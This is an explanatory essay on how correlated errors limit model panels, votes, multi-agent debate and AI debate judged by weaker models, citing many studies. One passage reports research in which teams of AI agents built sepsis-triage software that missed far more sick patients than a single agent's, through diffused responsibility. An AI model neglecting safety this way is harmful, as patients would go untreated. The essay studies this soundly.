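Asking more people or more models helps only if they don't all make the same mistakes. Errors are correlated when different reasoners make them on the same questions more often than they would by chance. Condorcet's theorem assumes independent errors, so the value of a vote or a cross-check depends heavily on how correlated real reasoners' errors are.

### The effective number of votes

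The effective number of votes is how many fully independent voters would carry as much information as a given panel. For k voters whose errors have an average correlation of r, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If r is 0, the formula gives k, and if r is 1, so that everyone errs on exactly the same questions, it gives 1. The formula comes from survey statistics. Averaging k independent measurements reduces the variance to 1/k of a single measurement's, but if the measurements have correlation r, the variance falls only to (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of a single measurement's. The formula gives the number of independent measurements that would achieve the same reduction.

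Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes nine language models provide. The models came from seven families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In two of the three datasets, they judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they chose between two hypotheses. Each item had 100 human labels, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the human majority. On the first dataset, MNLI, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes.

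| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes from nine models | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Effective votes from ten human labels (estimate) | 5.79 | 4.78 | 4.03 |
| Accuracy of the models' majority vote (%) | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 |
| Accuracy of the best single model (%) | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 |

The panel was never meaningfully better than its best member, and on two datasets it was clearly worse. A panel can still be useful to someone who doesn't know which member is best, since finding out takes labelled questions. By Kohli's estimate, a panel of nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94% of the MNLI items. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Adding similar judges would hardly help, because as the panel grows the formula approaches 1/r,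 or about 2.6 votes here.

Human annotators appear to be about twice as independent as the models. The human figures are rough because Kohli drew ten labels at random for each item instead of using labels from the same ten people throughout.

A larger difficulty is deciding what counts as an error. If 55 of 100 people think one sentence follows from another and 45 don't, nine models that side with the 45 are all counted as making the same error, though their reading may be defensible. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) warns more generally that pooling the labels of people who disagree gives a misleading, often flattering picture of AI judges. But ambiguity doesn't explain most of Kohli's result. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the effective number rose only to 2.67. On RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two responses and the right choice is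 fixed in advance, it was 1.99.

### The same wrong answer

If two models give different wrong answers to a question, they split the wrong votes, which might let the right answer win. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used the answers of over 350 models to examine how often models give the same wrong answer. On one set of multiple-choice questions with four options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the wrong options. On a second set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

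Models had more errors in common when they came from the same company, shared an architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers adjusted for these similarities. Using better models therefore reduces the number of errors but tends to make the remaining ones more alike. Faulty answer keys might explain part of the pattern, since good models would agree on the correct answer and all be marked wrong.

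Shared errors also affect grading. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, those less accurate than the grading model scored too high, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the grading model had made the same mistake.

Some overlap is unavoidable because hard questions are hard for everyone. *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026), a working paper from a small research organization, argues that question difficulty explains most of the overlap. Across 27,842 questions, a measure of agreement between models had a median of 0.498. The median correlation left after adjusting for each question's difficulty was −0.018. Kohli found the opposite on MNLI, where difficulty explained only 7 to 14% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

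Kohli and Zinner probably disagree because they measured difficulty differently. Kohli used disagreement among people. Zinner inferred difficulty from test results, so a question that many models fail because of a common misconception also counts as difficult. Voting gives a wrong answer whether the cause is a misconception or real difficulty, but the remedy differs. Correcting a shared misconception takes a different kind of reasoner, while a question that is really difficult takes a better one.

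### Questions that every member gets wrong

The co-failure rate is the share of questions that every member of a group gets wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses it to set an upper limit on a group's accuracy. If each member gives one answer, the limit is the group's coverage, which equals one minus the co-failure rate. No vote or other method of choosing among the members' answers can exceed this limit, because on the remaining questions no member gave the right answer.

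Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on MATH-500. Of the 330 problems that every model attempted, all 67 failed the same 17, a co-failure rate of 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 8.1%). The best model solved 83.6%, so a perfect selector could have added about 11 percentage points. Real selectors may achieve little of that gain. On a different mix of questions, Chen tried four ways of predicting which of 15 models to trust, and the best captured 9% of the possible gain, which could easily be due to chance.

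Multiple-choice questions can hide joint failure. On each of 130 questions from GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, at least one of 52 models was right. Chen then removed the answer options and asked 18 models to write their own answers. All 18 failed 10 of the 79 questions with complete results, or 12.7% (interval 6.2 to 22.0%). Using fewer models would have made joint failure somewhat more likely, but the loss of lucky guesses probably explains more of the difference. If 18 models guess independently among four options, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one is right. Lucky guesses raise the accuracy that perfect selection could reach, but provide no basis for selecting the right answer. The 12.7% also depends on the marking rule. Chen used a majority vote of up to five AI judges, and the rate would have been 3.8% if one judge's approval were enough and 24.1% if all had to approve.

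Pairwise correlations don't determine the co-failure rate. The table below, which follows an example in Chen's proof, shows which of three models (A, B and C) are wrong on four yes-or-no questions.

| | Wrong in group X | Wrong in group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | None | A, B and C |
| Question 2 | A and B | A |
| Question 3 | A and C | B |
| Question 4 | B and C | C |

In both groups, each model is wrong on two questions and each pair is wrong together on one. Independent models that are wrong half the time would be expected to overlap this much, so every pairwise correlation is 0 and the formula gives both groups three effective votes. Yet the co-failure rate is 0 in group X and 25% in group Y.

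The example also shows that a low co-failure rate doesn't guarantee an accurate majority vote. In group X, the majority is right only on question 1, although a perfect selector could get all four questions right. In group Y, the majority is wrong only on question 1. Someone planning to use a vote needs to know how often more than half the members are wrong at once, and pairwise correlations don't determine that either.

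Pairwise figures can badly understate how often a large group of models will all fail together. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations on MATH-500 predicted that all 67 models would fail together on 2.1% of problems, less than half the rate Chen observed.

The ceiling applies when a group chooses among its members' answers, but not when it can produce a new one. Suppose the task is to find the cost of 12 chairs at $15 each. One solver misreads the price as $14 and answers $168, while another miscounts the chairs and answers $195. Both are wrong, so a vote between their answers must fail. A third solver who sees their working could take the 12 from one and the $15 from the other and get $180. Running a test and then trying again can also produce a new answer.

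### Eight AI reviewers

Reviewing papers is a harder test of independence than labelling sentences, because reviewers can find many different faults. Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, ran up to eight models from different families on 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences and compared their reviews with the human ones. Individually, the models' scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as well as other humans' did. But eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as humans' errors, and their pooled reviews missed 33 to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers raised.

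In a related experiment, nine AI models made the final decision on each paper. According to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026), all nine contradicted the conference's actual decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read human reviews.

As in Kohli's experiment, the standard is human opinion. The NeurIPS experiments found that two human committees disagree on about a quarter of papers, so some of the "wrong" verdicts may have been better than the conference's. The main count of missed weaknesses also leaves out faults that only the models noticed. The comparison is still useful to a conference that wants to replace some human reviewers, since it shows how much of their contribution would be lost.

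Asking for more objections may recover some of the missing ones. In a test on ten papers, *More Than Mimicking Reviewers* (2026) had models generate a broad pool of concerns, remove duplicates and then add more. The pool covered 78.7% of the concerns a human panel had raised, but short, representative lists picked from it covered much less. The model that picks the list may also favor its own concerns. In 319 of 320 cases, a model called Sol chose concerns it had written, even without source labels.

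Human reviewers may also be growing less independent. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) found that reviews of the same conference paper now overlap more in both content and wording. The overlap rose even between reviews that a detector did not flag as AI-written, so detectable AI use doesn't explain the whole increase.

### Disagreement as a warning sign

Correlated errors weaken a vote, but disagreement can still show where to look for mistakes. In Kohli's MNLI test, the panel was right on 90.9% of the items on which all nine models agreed and on 63.1% of the rest. Checking every disputed item would catch about 250 of the panel's 280 errors, but 681 of the 1,000 items were disputed. The other 29 errors were unanimous. About one in eleven unanimous verdicts was therefore wrong, whereas independent judges would almost never all be wrong together.

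With only two models, disagreement exposes fewer errors. Suppose one model accepts 5% of false claims and another accepts 10%. If their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time, so the second model objects to nine tenths of the first one's errors. In general, the rate at which both accept a false claim is

p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. With a correlation of 0.3, this comes to about 2.5%, and the second model catches only half of the first one's errors.

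Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how independent models' errors are, using true-or-false claims and 15 openly available models. They read each model's verdict from its internal activity with a simple classifier trained to recognise truth. Disagreement between paired classifiers exposed about 40% of the more accurate one's errors. The classifiers shared fewer errors than the models' written answers did, but almost entirely because they were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers.

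Checking for contradictions can catch some of the errors that two models share. Gorbett and colleagues also asked models about the opposite of each claim. A model that agrees both that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72 must be wrong about one of them, and we can tell this without knowing which is correct. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this check caught between 30% and 78% of the errors that pairs of models shared, depending on the dataset. It can't catch an error when both models accept the same false claim and reject its opposite.

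### What makes alternatives differ

Several easy ways of varying the answers have little effect on shared errors. Kohli reworded the question, reversed the order of the labels and added randomness to the sampling, and the effective number of votes stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to write out their reasoning lowered it to 1.94. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies on their AI reviewers, including more varied models, reminders of missed weaknesses and instructions not to conform. None restored independent judgment while also improving the panel's scores.

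Using models from different companies is also a weak safeguard against shared errors. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the closest. In one of Gorbett and colleagues' comparisons, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models, that rate rose slightly. The accuracy of the two models mattered more than whether they came from the same family.

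Mixing different models can still be better than asking one model repeatedly if the models are about equally accurate. Chen compared three samples from the best model in a group with one answer from each of three models of similar accuracy. The correlation between errors was 0.80 for the repeated samples and 0.42 for the different models. On a set of hard multiple-choice questions, the mixed group scored higher in all 60 splits of the data, by an average of 2.7 percentage points. Its 2.0-point advantage on MATH-500 was not significant. When Chen combined models of unequal accuracy, the weaker models outvoted the strongest one, so the vote was on average less accurate than the best model alone, by 10 points on the hard questions.

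Giving reasoners separate inputs may also make them less likely to fail together. In *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake* (2026), Zinner asked eight AI systems to repair corrupted records. When all eight received the same corrupted version instead of separately drawn ones, the average failure rate barely changed (59.2% to 59.9%), but the share of records that all eight failed to repair rose from 4.6% to 7.0%. The experiment missed its own criteria for success, so this result is only suggestive. Different inputs also don't guarantee independence. In Zinner's earlier paper, changing how models got their evidence did less to reduce joint failure than replacing a model, contrary to the paper's prediction.

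*Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* applies the same idea to journals. If two reviewers read the same AI assessment, they may repeat its mistakes and investigate the same parts of the manuscript. Giving the assessment to only one reviewer can keep the other's investigation independent, as long as the other doesn't consult an AI model privately.

Neither a model's maker nor its instructions reliably predict which errors it will share with other models. The safest approach is to test the group on questions with known answers and compare what each model gets wrong. The test may show that the group would do better with fewer members. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors overlapped heavily with those of Claude and GPT-4o, raised the accuracy of Kohli's panel by 1.3 percentage points.

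## Does discussion add anything to a vote?

A vote can only return an answer that one of the models has already given. Models that read each other's work can combine the correct parts of two wrong answers, as in the example of the 12 chairs, or notice a mistake that most of them made. But they can also pick up each other's mistakes, so discussion is worth the extra computation only if it corrects more mistakes than it spreads.

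### How multi-agent debate works

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, introduced the usual form of discussion between models. Unlike the debates that Irving and colleagues proposed, it has no judge, and nobody has to win. It has four steps:

1. Several copies of a model, called agents, answer a question separately.
2. Each agent reads the others' answers and reasoning and writes an updated answer.
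3. The agents repeat the second step for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The most common final answer wins.

In one example, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent correctly calculated 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a total of 595 gems. The other made a mistake in the algebra and answered 225. After reading the correct solution, it accepted the 140 rubies but wrongly subtracted 35 from the emeralds and got 560. It reached 595 in the next round.

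Three ChatGPT agents that debated solved 81.8% of a set of arithmetic problems, compared with 69.0% for a majority vote and 67.0% for one agent. On school mathematics, debate scored 85.0%, the vote 81.0% and one agent 77.0%, each with an uncertainty of about four points, so debate's lead over the vote could be due to chance. Du and colleagues also found cases in which every agent's first answer was wrong but the group reached the right one.

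Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, found that once a model is confident in an answer, reflecting on it produces no new ideas, even if the answer is wrong. They called this degeneration of thought. To prevent it, they told one agent to disagree with another and had a third decide when the pair had found the solution. Their 200 test questions all had tempting wrong answers. For example, if a circle rolls once around another with three times its radius, how many times does it turn? Most people would say three, but the answer is four because the trip around the larger circle adds a turn. GPT-3.5 got 26.0% of the questions right alone, 29.5% with a vote and 37.0% with debate.

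The vote may have been at a disadvantage. Liang and colleagues report setting the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0. If they also did this for the vote, the sampled answers would have been nearly identical, so counting them could hardly have helped.

### Giving the vote the same budget

A debate in which three agents answer and then revise produces at least six responses, while a vote among three agents takes only three. If the debate does better, the reason may be that it used more computation. A fair test gives the vote as many responses as the debate. Even this slightly favours debate, because the agents also read each other's responses, which uses more tokens.

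In a second useful comparison, each agent revises its answer without seeing anyone else's. Models often change their answers when asked to think again, and without this comparison an experimenter could mistake those changes for the effect of discussion.

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) ran debates among five agents on seven sets of questions. They tested three ways of passing messages, each with two, three or five rounds, and compared these nine versions with a vote on the agents' first answers. The vote used less computation than any of the debates.

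| Average accuracy over seven tests (%) | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Best version of debate | 73.8 | 69.9 |
| Vote on the first answers | 76.9 | 72.4 |

The vote beat even the best version of debate for both models, and longer debates generally did worse than short ones. But for Qwen, the whole difference comes from one arithmetic test, on which the vote scored 99% and the debate 76%. On the other six tests, the debate averaged 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. Llama's results are more consistent, with the vote ahead on six of the seven tests. These results are good evidence that debate adds little to a vote, which takes less computation, but weaker evidence that debate usually makes results worse.

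### Why belief can stay the same on average

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, an agent keeps a count for each possible answer and gives each answer with probability equal to its share of the total. Whenever the agent receives a peer's answer, it adds one to that answer's count.

Suppose an agent has a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 3/5, or 0.6. It listens to one peer with the same belief. With probability 0.6 the peer gives the right answer, and the agent's belief rises to 4/6. With probability 0.4 the peer gives the wrong answer, and the belief falls to 3/6. On average, the belief afterwards is

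0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6.

The agent is now more confident or less confident than before, but on average it is no closer to the truth. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Choi and colleagues proved that an agent's belief behaves this way over any number of rounds if its peers' average belief in the right answer always equals its own. If the peer were instead right 90% of the time, the agent's average belief in the right answer would rise to 0.65, but the peer would lose accuracy by listening to the agent.

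The theorem covers only each agent's belief, so the final vote can still get worse. Suppose five agents all start with counts of 3 and 2. A vote on their first answers is right 68% of the time, as in the earlier example of Condorcet's theorem. If each agent adds all five answers to its counts and answers again, each is still right 60% of the time, but the vote is right only 67% of the time. The vote gets worse because the agents have updated on the same five answers, which makes their errors correlated.

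Defenders of debate have a strong objection to this model, which is that its agents count answers and ignore reasons. The agent that answered 225 in the gem problem changed its mind because it could follow the other's calculation. If right answers tend to come with better reasons, they should carry more weight. Suppose hearing the right answer adds 2 to its count, while hearing a wrong answer adds 1. The average belief after listening to one peer is then

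0.6 × 5/7 + 0.4 × 3/6 ≈ 0.63,

and it keeps rising with further rounds. The theorem therefore shows that discussion can't improve beliefs among equals who treat it as a poll. It can't show whether real models treat it that way, because it assumes that they do.

Choi and colleagues found that the agents' average accuracy stayed almost flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts. When the researchers used the answer key to stop agents from abandoning right answers, Qwen's average rose to as much as 83.6%, so the agents had been losing many right answers. An answer key isn't available in practice. Having agents keep an answer that matched the majority doesn't require one, but it scored at most about 76%, slightly less than the plain vote.

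### Tests with matched budgets

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) used four tests to compare a three-round debate among three agents with a vote among nine separate samples. The 23 models were mostly small, because the largest models already answer nearly all such questions correctly. A single agent averaged 80.4% correct, debate 84.4% and the vote 84.8%. The difference between debate and the vote was significant only on commonsense questions, where the vote led by 2.3 points. Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total, mostly because the agents reread each other's work. Almost all of its benefit came from the first exchange.

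In one comparison, debate at first trailed the vote by 1.8 points. Ferreira and colleagues then discovered that some long transcripts had filled the model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once, and left no room for an answer. With larger windows, the gap almost disappeared. Other reports that debate does harm may have the same flaw.

*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) compared debate among ten agents with self-correction, in which each agent revised its own answer alone before the vote. It tested three small models on hard mathematics and science questions. Self-correction scored higher in all six comparisons, though the difference was not significant for Llama. Debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. Debate did worst with Ministral-3-8B on mathematics, scoring 20.7% against 48.3% for self-correction. At least one agent in the debate had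 the right answer on 53.0% of these problems, but the group chose that answer in only 39% of those cases.

Bertalanič and Fortuna also gave agents reasoning from unrelated problems instead of their peers' reasoning. Accuracy was higher with the irrelevant text in five of the six comparisons, so it's hard to claim that the agents learned much from their peers' arguments. But Bertalanič and Fortuna shortened each peer's reasoning to about 140 tokens, which may have removed the step an agent needed.

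*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative comparison. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam set. On the roughly one-fifth of questions where they disagreed, each agent answered again under three separate conditions, starting each time from its own first answer.

| What agents saw before answering again | Agents' accuracy on disputed questions (%) | Vote's accuracy on all questions (%) | Tokens per question |
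|---|---|---|---|
| No second answer | 36.9 | 76.22 | 3,500 |
| Nothing new | 42.2 | 77.35 | 4,469 |
| Peers' answers | 44.5 | 77.18 | 4,522 |
| Peers' answers and reasoning | 45.9 | 77.35 | 7,019 |

Full debate made individual agents more accurate than private reflection did, but the votes were equally accurate. Compared with private reflection, debate changed the vote from wrong to right on 107 questions and from right to wrong on another 107. Agents can easily become more accurate individually without improving the vote. If three of the five agents are already right, persuading the other two raises the agents' average accuracy but doesn't change the vote's outcome.

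### Results that favour debate

Models in mixed teams seem to correct each other better than copies of one model do. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiments, teams of different models overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. But a vote among nine samples from the same mix of models was slightly more accurate than debate (89.4% versus 88.4%). A larger vote also overturns wrong majorities. If two of the first three answers are wrong but the right answer is the most likely one overall, six more samples will often put it ahead.

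*MADIAVE* (Huang and Caragea, 2025) reported a clearer win for debate. Two GPT-4o agents had to infer details of 1,610 products, such as neckline style, from a picture and a short text. The paper gives scores of 87.91% for a five-round debate and 86.69% for a vote among ten samples, with ten responses used in each. But the 87.91% matches the score we get by taking the best round for each of the five product categories. The paper's table gives 86.83% for the actual five-round debate, which means it got about two more products right than the vote. The two-round debate's score of 87.42% is more impressive because it used only four responses, although Huang and Caragea identified two rounds as the best length on the same products.

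Debate may be most useful when the sampled answers all differ, leaving a vote with no majority. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) allowed each method up to 960 tokens per question. Debate beat a three-sample vote in two of their four comparisons and lost the other two. Llama's three samples all differed on 74 questions that required linking several facts. The vote was right on 16% of these questions and debate on 35%. Ministral showed a weaker version of the same pattern. However, debate used much more of its token allowance than the vote did, so some of the gain may come from longer reasoning.

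An assistant could therefore vote first and debate only when the samples all differ. Hu and colleagues tried this, and it beat the best single method by 1.3 points for Llama and 1.7 for Ministral, but both gains could be due to chance. The rule also skips some useful debates. Llama's debate was right and its vote wrong on 47 questions, and on 17 of these, according to the published counts, all three samples had given the same wrong answer.

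### Persuasion and conformity

An agent that changes its answer during a debate may have found a mistake, followed the other agents or simply changed its mind. Hao and colleagues' three conditions help separate these possibilities. On the disputed questions, agents changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered alone, so many of the changes in an ordinary debate probably have nothing to do with the other agents.

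When agents saw only which answers their peers had chosen, they switched to a peer's answer in 29% of the cases where they had kept their own after private reflection. This is conformity, because the agents had no reasons to evaluate. The switches corrected 349 wrong answers, replaced 295 right answers with wrong ones, and replaced 316 wrong answers with other wrong ones. Following others' answers isn't necessarily a mistake, since agreement is some evidence that an answer is right.

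Another 487 answers survived both private reflection and the bare list of answers but changed once the agent read its peers' reasoning. These changes are the best candidates for real persuasion, yet more of them made a right answer wrong (166) than made a wrong answer right (146). This count leaves out agents that had already switched, and reading reasons may have helped those more easily moved agents more. Exam questions also often depend on remembered facts, and a confident explanation based on a false memory can look just like a good one.

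Hao and colleagues then used the answer key to control how many of an agent's four peers were right. With no correct peer, the agent was right 5.6% of the time. One correct peer raised this to 14.0%, two to 61.2% and three to 89.2%. A lone correct agent therefore seldom persuaded the others, which is a serious weakness in a method meant to rescue answers that a vote would reject. If agents mostly follow the majority, discussion adds little to a vote and takes more computation.

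One possible remedy is to stop the majority from repeating itself. *Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that passes on only the responses that differ most from each other and from the majority's answer. Agents also see each response's confidence and the answer that won the last vote. The method scored 2 to 10 points higher than ordinary debate for each of four small models, and 1 to 6 points higher than a vote. However, the vote doesn't appear to have had the same budget, so the method's lead over voting is weaker evidence than its lead over ordinary debate.

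### When each agent has only part of the job

In a debate, every agent answers the whole question, whereas AI teams at work often divide a job into parts. Discussion can then fail because nobody checks the whole job. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* that teams of models can behave less ethically than a single model, even though developers had trained each model to behave well. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams*.

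In one task, a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same Anthropic model, built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's software had a detection rate 59 percentage points lower than software built by a single agent. The gap was 35 or 36 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and five points or less for two less capable models.

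Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat partly closed it for some models. Putting one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change any file, helped more. The most reliable remedy was to combine this with a written safety specification from the manager.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, notice that it missed sick patients and try to fix it. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, though they explained the gap less well for a news recommender. The experiment has no single right answer, because the score measures how far a team favoured safety over cost. Still, it suggests that a critic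 needs a clear duty and the power to act on what it finds.

### Why discussion may help people more

When people solve logic problems together, discussion often works better than a vote. In Peter Wason's selection task, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must decide which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. They commonly choose E alone, or E and 4. The right choice is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could. A vote usually picks a common wrong answer, but in a discussion, one person who understands why the 7 matters can explain it to the others in a sentence.

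Discussion works for people because the explanation is easy to check and somebody in the group has thought of it. Copies of one model are more likely to miss the same point, and Hao and colleagues' agents seldom followed a lone correct peer. Many of the questions used to test models also depend on knowledge, which makes an argument harder to check. Some of the benefit people get from discussion may come from extra thinking time, since a vote on their first answers doesn't include that time. The early comparisons with models had the same weakness.

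Liang and colleagues' questions are the closest to Wason's, and debate beat voting on them by a fairly large margin. But they used GPT-3.5, and the vote they compared debate with may have been very weak. Repeating the experiment with current models, a vote among properly varied answers and equal budgets would show whether models can also benefit from discussion when one of them finds what the majority missed.

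## Can a judge tell which side is right?

A judge can hear every relevant fact from opposing advocates and still pick the wrong side. Fuller's defence of the adversary system and the proofs about AI debate both assume that a judge who has heard the arguments will decide well. Experimenters can test this by recording a judge's answer before and after the arguments and comparing both with the truth.

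### Mock trials in the 1970s

In 1972, John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind of the University of North Carolina tested Fuller's idea that hearing two advocates keeps a judge from settling on an early answer. The legal scholar Damaska describes the experiment in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*. Student judges decided whether a man who had used force against an attacker in a tavern brawl had acted in lawful self-defence. They heard 50 short statements of fact, half favourable to the man and half unfavourable. In the adversary version, a "prosecution" student read the unfavourable statements and a "defense" student read the others. In the nonadversary version, one person read all 50. The experimenters had led half of the judges to expect a guilty defendant.

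Judges who did not expect guilt decided much the same way in both versions. Those who expected guilt convicted more often when one person read all the statements than in the adversary version. The difference was greatest partway through, when they had heard only the statements against the defendant. The judges in the adversary version probably held back from convicting because they knew the defence had yet to speak.

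Damaska objected that the case had no correct verdict. The judges who followed their expectation may have been right, so the experiment measured resistance to bias but not accuracy. He also thought it misrepresented inquisitorial trials, because the student judges questioned nobody in either version. He proposed filming a staged crime, showing the film to witnesses, holding both kinds of trial, and checking the judges' findings against the film.

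A judge who only listens can still be biased. Scientific American's *Tentative Verdicts Distort Jurors' Final Decisions* describes experiments by Kurt Carlson and Edward Russo in which students read about a mock civil case. Those who began to lean towards one side interpreted new evidence in its favour.

### When the facts are against an advocate

A judge's decision also depends on what the advocates find and choose to pass on. Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, studied this with 104 first-year law students, who acted as lawyers in a similar case. The students used points to buy facts, with each fact requiring more points than the last, and then chose which facts to send to the judge. Some students were partisans, whose pay depended partly on winning, while others were neutral and were told to help the judge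 reach a fair and accurate decision. The experimenters controlled whether 25, 50 or 75% of the facts a student found were favourable.

Partisans searched harder only when they were losing. With 25% of the facts on their side, they bought an average of 26 facts, compared with about 20 for neutral lawyers. With 50 or 75%, the two groups didn't differ significantly. Partisans also sent the judge almost nothing that hurt their client. The researchers then matched the students into pairs to see what mix of facts a judge would have received:

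| Facts found, for side A and side B (%) | Sent by two neutral lawyers | Sent by two partisans | Sent by a partisan for A and a neutral lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | about 50–50 | about 50–50 | 60–40 |
| 25–75 | about 25–75 | 36–64 | 33–67 |

Two partisans therefore made the weaker side look stronger than it was in the facts they had found. Whether this helps a judge depends on how representative those facts were. If the full evidence was evenly balanced and the lawyers happened to find more for one side, 36–64 is closer to the truth than 25–75. If the facts they found were typical of the full evidence, 36–64 is further from the truth. Nobody decided these cases, so the experiment can't show which system leads to more correct verdicts.

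Lind and colleagues also asked the students how fair everyone had been. Partisan lawyers rated their own conduct as less fair than neutral lawyers rated theirs. Neutral lawyers thought partisan opponents were less fair than neutral ones, except when the facts favoured the opponent. Thibaut and Walker later studied what makes a procedure seem fair, which is separate from whether it is accurate. Whether people accept or resent a verdict may depend on whether they got to present their case, regardless of whether the verdict is correct.

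A judge also can't rely on how strongly an advocate believes their own case. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review article, argues that playing a partisan role skews how lawyers interpret evidence and what they believe about the case. In the 1973 experiment, partisans facing other partisans sent the judge slightly more facts that hurt their own clients, possibly because they mistook those facts for helpful ones.

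### AI debates up to 2024

To see what an opponent adds, researchers usually compare AI debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge decides. Experimenters often assign the adviser an answer that is wrong half the time, so a judge who always believes the adviser scores 50% on questions with two choices.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises the earlier results. Parrish and colleagues reported in 2022 that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about a text. Michael and colleagues in 2023 and Khan and colleagues in 2024 let the debaters read a passage that the judge couldn't see, and debate worked better than consultancy. The advantage shrank when the judge could see the passage too, so some of it probably came from debaters quoting useful lines. In 2024, Kenton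 and colleagues tried mathematics, coding and logic problems with no hidden text, using weak models to judge stronger ones. Debate had a smaller lead over consultancy, and debate didn't reliably beat the judge answering alone.

Assigning the adviser an answer can also make consultancy look worse than it is. A real assistant would normally defend the answer it thinks is right, so some later experiments use open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses which answer to argue for.

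### A critic and a judge who can check

In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, every model could see the whole problem, and none had to defend an answer it thought was wrong. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. A critic running on the same model said whether it agreed and why, and each side spoke twice. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the baseline, called open consultancy, the proposer argued alone. The problems were 976 programming tasks, whose solutions could be checked with hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out the rule behind examples of coloured grids.

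Most of the solutions were right, so a judge who approved everything would have looked quite accurate. The researchers therefore used macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "right" and "wrong" verdicts. Each F1 score is 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of those verdicts that are correct and R is the share of solutions deserving that verdict that receive it. If 75 of 100 solutions are right and the judge approves all 100, accuracy is 75%, but the F1 scores are 0.86 for "right" and 0 for "wrong", so macro-F1 is 0.43.

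The table shows how many points debate added to this score compared with consultancy, and the effect of adding only the critic's opening statement to the bare solution. The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some checking of its own.

| Debaters and judge | Gain from full debate | Gain from one critique | Judge checked, consultancy (%) | Judge checked, debate (%) |
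|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 14.0 | 18.5 | 99 | 98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 14.0 | 17.7 | 88 | 91 |
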